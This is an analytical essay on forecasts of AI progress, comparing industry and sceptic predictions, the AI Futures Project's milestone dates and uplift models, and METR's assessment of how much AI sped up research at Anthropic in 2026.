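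Such wording also matters in judging an earlier prediction. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, but he did not specify whose code he meant. Six months later the prediction was clearly false for the software industry as a whole. In October he maintained that it had come true inside Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with.

Todd, who found company leaders only slightly too optimistic, adds that it would have worked well to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months. If longer promises also took one to three times as long as stated, Anthropic's powerful AI would arrive between late 2026 and early 2031, and OpenAI's automated researcher between March 2028 and early 2033. That is a large extrapolation, since delays need not grow in proportion to the time originally promised.

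Leaders have a commercial reason to exaggerate, but they also see models before anyone else and decide what their companies work on. Todd gives an example of a bold industry forecast that was more accurate than a sceptic's. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few to predict AI's progress in mathematics. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

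### Forecasts of slow progress

Sceptics have published fewer dated claims. The most influential case for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to rebuild their work around a new technology before they gain much from it. They also doubt that greater intelligence would give AI unlimited power, since many problems can only be solved through slow trials in the real world.

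Most of this can't be checked by the end of 2027, but Narayanan and Kapoor make one specific prediction, that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They give no deadline, so a single clear defeat for the human teams at any time would count against them. The prediction has held so far, since the best professionals and the best bots were statistically tied in Metaculus's summer 2026 comparison. It will have failed if bots take a clear lead by the end of 2027 that includes geopolitical questions.

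Narayanan and Kapoor make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. This prediction is harder to test because a realistic experiment would be unethical.

The lack of any large effect on output or employment by late 2026 fits their view, but it also fits fast views such as Kokotajlo's 2021 story, which has no such effect by 2026. The speed of adoption is more informative. According to Todd, most forecasters on the LEAP panel expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. He forecasts 12% by 2027. Use would then have doubled in about two years, but most work would still involve no AI, so both sides could cite the result as support.

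*My AI Predictions for 2027* makes riskier predictions. It predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat many video games it has never played, but still won't be able to write clever prose, invent products that people want or make important scientific breakthroughs "except by accident". It also predicts that useful humanoid robots will exist only as demonstrations. If mathematics counts as science, the claim about breakthroughs has already failed, because AI systems solved dozens of well-known open problems in 2026, too many to be accidental. Testing the claim about prose would require a panel of judges, and testing the one about robots would require a definition of "useful".

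Marcus writes in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI will not arrive in 2027 or during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Whether this prediction holds will depend on how AGI is defined. Under Aschenbrenner's definition, an AI that could fully replace an AI researcher would be enough, even if robots still performed poorly.

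## Forecasts of when AI research will be automated

Aschenbrenner and the AI Futures Project expect much faster AI progress once AI can do the work of AI researchers, so their forecasts for the late 2020s depend heavily on when that happens. The AI Futures Project revised its dates three times in 2026. The largest change came in November, after METR published the results of eleven weeks' work at Anthropic.

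### Three milestones

The AI Futures Project forecasts three milestones:

- Automated Coder (AC): the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR): a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI): an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which could automate all white-collar work.

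The first two definitions compare extreme choices that no company is likely to face. Suppose a company's engineers would finish 100 units of work a week without AI, AI would finish 120 without the engineers, and together they finish 2,000. The company has an Automated Coder, but dismissing all its engineers would cut its weekly output from 2,000 units to 120. If companies keep hiring engineers, that is therefore weak evidence that AI has not reached the milestone.

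Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, uses a much stricter test: AI research is fully automated when the leading company could dismiss its whole technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. If the example above described research, dismissing the staff would cut output by 94%. Cotra warns that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast.

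### Faster coding and faster progress

AI can speed up coding far more than it speeds up AI progress, because coding is only part of research and experiments need computing power. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, examined both speedups using a figure from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that code per engineer in the second quarter of 2026 was eight times its earlier level.

- Kwa assumes that coding took half of researchers' time before AI and that AI helps with nothing else. In a standard economic model, research output per person then rises by 8^0.5, or 2.83 times.
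- Ryan Greenblatt has suggested that the pace of AI research grows with labour to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45. On that formula, researchers who are 2.83 times as productive make research 2.83^0.55, or 1.77 times, as fast.
- To double the pace of research with the same compute, researchers would have to be 3.5 times as productive.

The overall gain of 2.83 times hardly depends on how well coding can substitute for other research work. If it is a poor substitute, the eightfold rise in code means researchers code about 23 times as fast but spend only 17% of their time on it, for an overall gain of 2.75 times. If it is a very good substitute, they code about four times as fast and do little else, and the gain is 3.07 times.

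The factor of eight is the weak point. Anthropic itself says it almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality. AI may use more lines to do the same job, and staff may write programs they would not have bothered to write by hand. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers' finished work had perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing eight by 1.8 gives 4.4, which lowers the gain per researcher to about two. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, and he notes that others at METR disagree with him.

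These distinctions explain some apparent contradictions. In April 2026, Anthropic stated that AI had not come close to doubling the company's overall progress, even though its staff were producing eight times as much code that quarter.

### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

The AI Futures Model, published in December 2025 to replace the April 2025 timelines model, estimates how much effective compute a company would need to train an Automated Coder. It originally had one way of setting this amount, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added two more in August 2026.

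The original method extends METR's time-horizon trend. As in the April 2025 model, the forecast date depends heavily on the required horizon and on whether the doubling time gets shorter. It is unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough.

The second method, which the AI Futures Project prefers, uses coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the quantity that grows is uplift minus 1. A simple version needs three inputs, given here with Kokotajlo's median estimates:

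- AI currently makes software engineers at the leading companies twice as fast, so uplift minus 1 is 1.
- An Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, so uplift minus 1 must reach 19.
- The quantity doubles every five months.

Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, that puts the arrival of the Automated Coder in May 2028. The table changes one input at a time.

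| Changed input | Doublings needed | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | May 2028 |
| Doubling every 3.6 months | 4.25 | November 2027 |
| Current uplift of 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| Current uplift of 1.04 | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |
| Required uplift of 32 | 5.0 | September 2028 |

The required uplift of 20 is a guess, but the date is not very sensitive to it. The full model gives 32 in its median case, which delays arrival by about four months. By comparison, the forecasters in 2025 disagreed about whether the required time horizon was six weeks or ten years.

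Current uplift matters more, and estimates of it vary widely. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly a lower bound, while an Anthropic staff survey gave an average of 4. The growth rate also comes partly from Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus 1 therefore grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Adjusting for the unusual strength of Anthropic's Mythos Preview lengthens the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

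The third method uses the growth of AI revenue. Kokotajlo got similar dates from all three methods, which the project considers somewhat encouraging. But the measures are closely related, since a better coding agent completes longer tasks, helps engineers more and brings in more money. All three methods could give dates that are too early if coding agents improved quickly and then stalled on work that is harder to check.

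### How the medians moved

The project's forecasters moved their dates later during 2025. In April 2025, Lifland's median for the Superhuman Coder was 2030. By the start of 2026, his median for the Automated Coder, a similar milestone, was early 2032. The forecasters then moved their dates earlier with each update.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
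| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| 80% range in August | January 2027 – April 2030 | June 2027 – October 2070 | January 2027 – January 2050 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the April change mostly to faster growth in METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of their doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, he also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years of work to one.

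A rough calculation suggests that the shorter doubling time mattered more than the lower requirement. Going from an 80% horizon of about 1.5 hours to one working year of 2,000 hours takes 10.4 doublings. Saving 1.5 months on each brings the date about 16 months closer. Lowering the requirement from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, which saves another six months. The full model moved Kokotajlo's median by about 18 months, less than the 22-month total, because it includes other factors.

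By August, Kokotajlo's median was about six months earlier than the simple uplift calculation. That calculation doesn't include the somewhat faster doublings of uplift that he and his colleagues expect. The August forecasts also assume that companies advance as fast as technically feasible. If companies or governments deliberately slow development, nobody will be able to score the forecasts properly.

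In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that the project's next milestone, a Superhuman AI Researcher, would arrive before 2029, and he expected the fastest progress of the three forecasters. In November, Lifland and colleagues all expected one in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

### Trials and staff surveys

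Randomised trials, which randomly assign the tasks people may do with AI, should be the best way to measure uplift. The developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Kwa attributes this partly to inexperience with the tools, which were also much weaker than today's.

METR's February 2026 update found that AI made developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought these figures were too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. This problem gets worse as the tools improve, and Kwa reports that it eventually stopped METR from running a trial at all. Participants in a METR survey reported an uplift of around 2x, but people judge their own speed badly.

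Anthropic's staff surveys have the same weakness and some others. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and concluded that the staff survey in it offered little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and the framing of the questions may have influenced the answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR still agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but it relied on other evidence.

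It is also unclear what people mean when they report an uplift of 4. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives one literal reading, in which AI helps as much as if every employee could do everything, including thinking and holding meetings, four times as fast. The post calls a gain of that size very unlikely. Employees may instead have been thinking of the tasks where AI helps most.

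OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, and it declared its research-intern goal met. It expected overall progress to increase less than these measures of activity, because AI research has many possible bottlenecks.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The data covered unreleased models, but METR did not ask to try them. METR took no payment, though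 Anthropic let it use its models for free.

METR's main public measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It compares growth since October 2025 with growth before then.

| Measure | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in Anthropic's index, relative to the earlier rate | 1.9 | 1.5–2.8 (95% interval) |
| The same comparison under other choices of analysis | – | 1.1–2.9 |
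| The comparison with models from all developers | 1.4 | – |
| METR's overall judgement for Anthropic | About 2 | 1.3–3 would not surprise METR |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | About 80% | Substantially uncertain |

A factor of 1.9 means that Anthropic made almost as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two. The figure for all developers may be lower because Anthropic's older scores understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

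METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought causes other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025, but that AI was responsible for most of the extra speed by October 2026. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

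Readers can't check the most important parts of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did this because the information could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that evidence had been removed and describe it in general terms. METR acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

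METR also disclosed some pressures on its own judgement. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR noted that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities. None of this is a reason to think that METR's estimate is too high or too low, but no second team repeated the work.

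Anthropic's internal estimate was close to METR's. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two, though Benzinga (2026) noted that the company had become less confident of this because its tests were saturating. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

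### How "twice as fast" became 1.7

Lifland and colleagues needed to know how much of the acceleration came from AI. If the contributions multiply and AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in speed, AI alone makes progress 2^0.8, or about 1.74, times as fast, which agrees with their figure of 1.7. Everything else contributes a factor of 1.15. If the contributions added instead, AI alone would make progress 1.8 times as fast.

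With the same 80% share, METR's uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 becomes 1.2 to 2.4 for AI alone, and the 1.4 for all developers becomes 1.3. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had considered 1.3 the top of the likely range for 2026.

Even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that by November 2026 AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Lifland and colleagues therefore tried several other ways to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

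| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's judgement about which experiments to run | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the uplift gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the model's runs that reach 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

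Adding the condition that AI sped up progress by a factor of only 1.2 in May makes the last date later, because the runs that meet it have slower growth. The first four methods assume that AI does not speed up its own improvement any further, so their dates could be too late. These methods also share much of their evidence, since most depend on METR's report, Anthropic's index or Anthropic's staff.

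Selecting runs that match 1.7 treats an uncertain estimate as if it were correct. A forecaster who gave such a high figure less than a 4% chance should normally doubt the measurement as well as the model. For example, suppose the model's median for November was 1.25, with a 4% chance of a value above 1.7, and METR's estimate has an 80% range of 1.2 to 2.4. Combining the two on a logarithmic scale, with more weight on the more precise one, gives about 1.4. Evidence METR saw but could not publish may justify a higher figure, but outsiders cannot judge how much higher.

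If either estimate, 1.7 or 2, is right, researchers must have become much more productive. Cotra (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026) reasons backwards from a doubling of overall progress. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation and did not see the full report.

- Training compute is not growing faster than before, so better algorithms must account for all of the extra speed. They would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, or 2 to 3 times allowing for uncertainty.
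- Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
- Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the new pace, the uplift needed to sustain it may be about 10.

Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12, close to Cotra's estimate of 10, but self-reports have been unreliable and Cotra considers her estimate very uncertain. Kwa's central estimate for the spring was 2.5. For uplift to rise from 2.5 to 10 by November, uplift minus 1 would have had to double about every two and a third months, twice as fast as Kokotajlo assumed in August. Either the tools improved extraordinarily quickly over the summer, or at least one of the estimates is badly off.

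### The case for later dates

Anthropic's progress may have accelerated because it began large-scale reinforcement learning, which its rivals already used. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a long-running thread on LessWrong, responds to METR's report by comparing the companies' scores on the public capabilities index. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and then held steady. Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speedup, because they were not good enough in 2024, so Anthropic's may not have depended on them either.

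This would also explain why the estimate for all developers is only 1.4. METR partly addresses this in its report, where it accepts that other causes contributed at first and attributes only the current pace mainly to AI. But its reasons for attributing the current pace to AI are redacted.

The same chart can also be read as showing one large jump for Anthropic, followed by a milder acceleration. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a line through Anthropic's largest models fits well if it jumps at Mythos and is 1.63 times as steep afterwards. Mowshowitz points out that the public models' scores alone are compatible with a jump and no change in pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out.

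A shortage of compute could also limit the gains. By Greenblatt's formula, researchers would have to be about 12 times as productive to make research four times as fast with the same chips. Kwa replies that compute is tripling every year, which raises research input by a factor of about 1.6 even if labour stays the same. But that growth already contributed to the earlier pace of progress, and Cotra explains that it helped make up for ideas becoming harder to find. Growth in compute is therefore a better reason to expect progress to continue than to expect it to keep accelerating.

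Self-report bias would create a false trend only if it grew over time. If staff always claim twice the true gain, the old and new figures are both too high, but the doubling time stays the same. The bias might grow if people enjoy using the newer tools more or know that their employer expects good results. METR's main estimate avoids this problem by using benchmark scores, but those cover well-specified tasks. Naam's figures suggest that AI handles much shorter tasks on real work inside OpenAI and Google.

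Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, made the best-known case for later dates in a conversation with Kokotajlo. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion before 2029 will produce AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040.

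Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about a software-only singularity, in which AI keeps finding ways to get more research out of a fixed supply of chips and data. To produce a decade of progress in months, this feedback would have to continue through many factors of ten. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to expect that. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. He expects today's limitations, such as how much data AI needs to learn something, to disappear quickly then. This answers the objection about those limitations only if AI can automate research while it still has them.

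Erdil's median is 2040, but he puts substantial probability on the next few years and spreads the rest over decades. An explosion before 2029 would favour Kokotajlo's view by more than 2.5 to 1, and its absence would favour Erdil's by more than 1.6 to 1. For 2027, Erdil expects two developments that are far easier to check than a software-only singularity: AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store, and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed under AI control.

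Some people who accept METR's result still doubt the new dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He points out that small changes in the rate of acceleration can shift the date a lot.

### Could an outsider tell?

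There is already disagreement about whether even a simpler threshold has been met. Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as the plausible cause. In its filing to sell shares, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra reads METR's report to mean that it already has. In a separate document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the company's models had crossed its early warning threshold by 15 July, a finding that became public in November.

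An Automated Coder or a Superhuman AI Researcher would be even harder to recognise, because both definitions depend on what a company would choose in a situation it will never face. A company could get some evidence by having one team work for a month without AI while AI alone attempted the same projects. But it would lose a month of that team's normal output and have little reason to publish the result. Outsiders also can't see the best systems, because companies use new models internally before releasing them and never release some of them.

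A forecasting question for 2027 could avoid the counterfactual by asking about a measurement, such as whether METR will report by the end of the year that Anthropic's index is growing at least three times as fast as it did before October 2025. Growth should stay near twice the earlier rate if reinforcement learning caused most of the change, and rise further if AI is speeding up its own development. The answer would also depend on whether Anthropic invites METR back and whether the index still has benchmarks that its models can't saturate.
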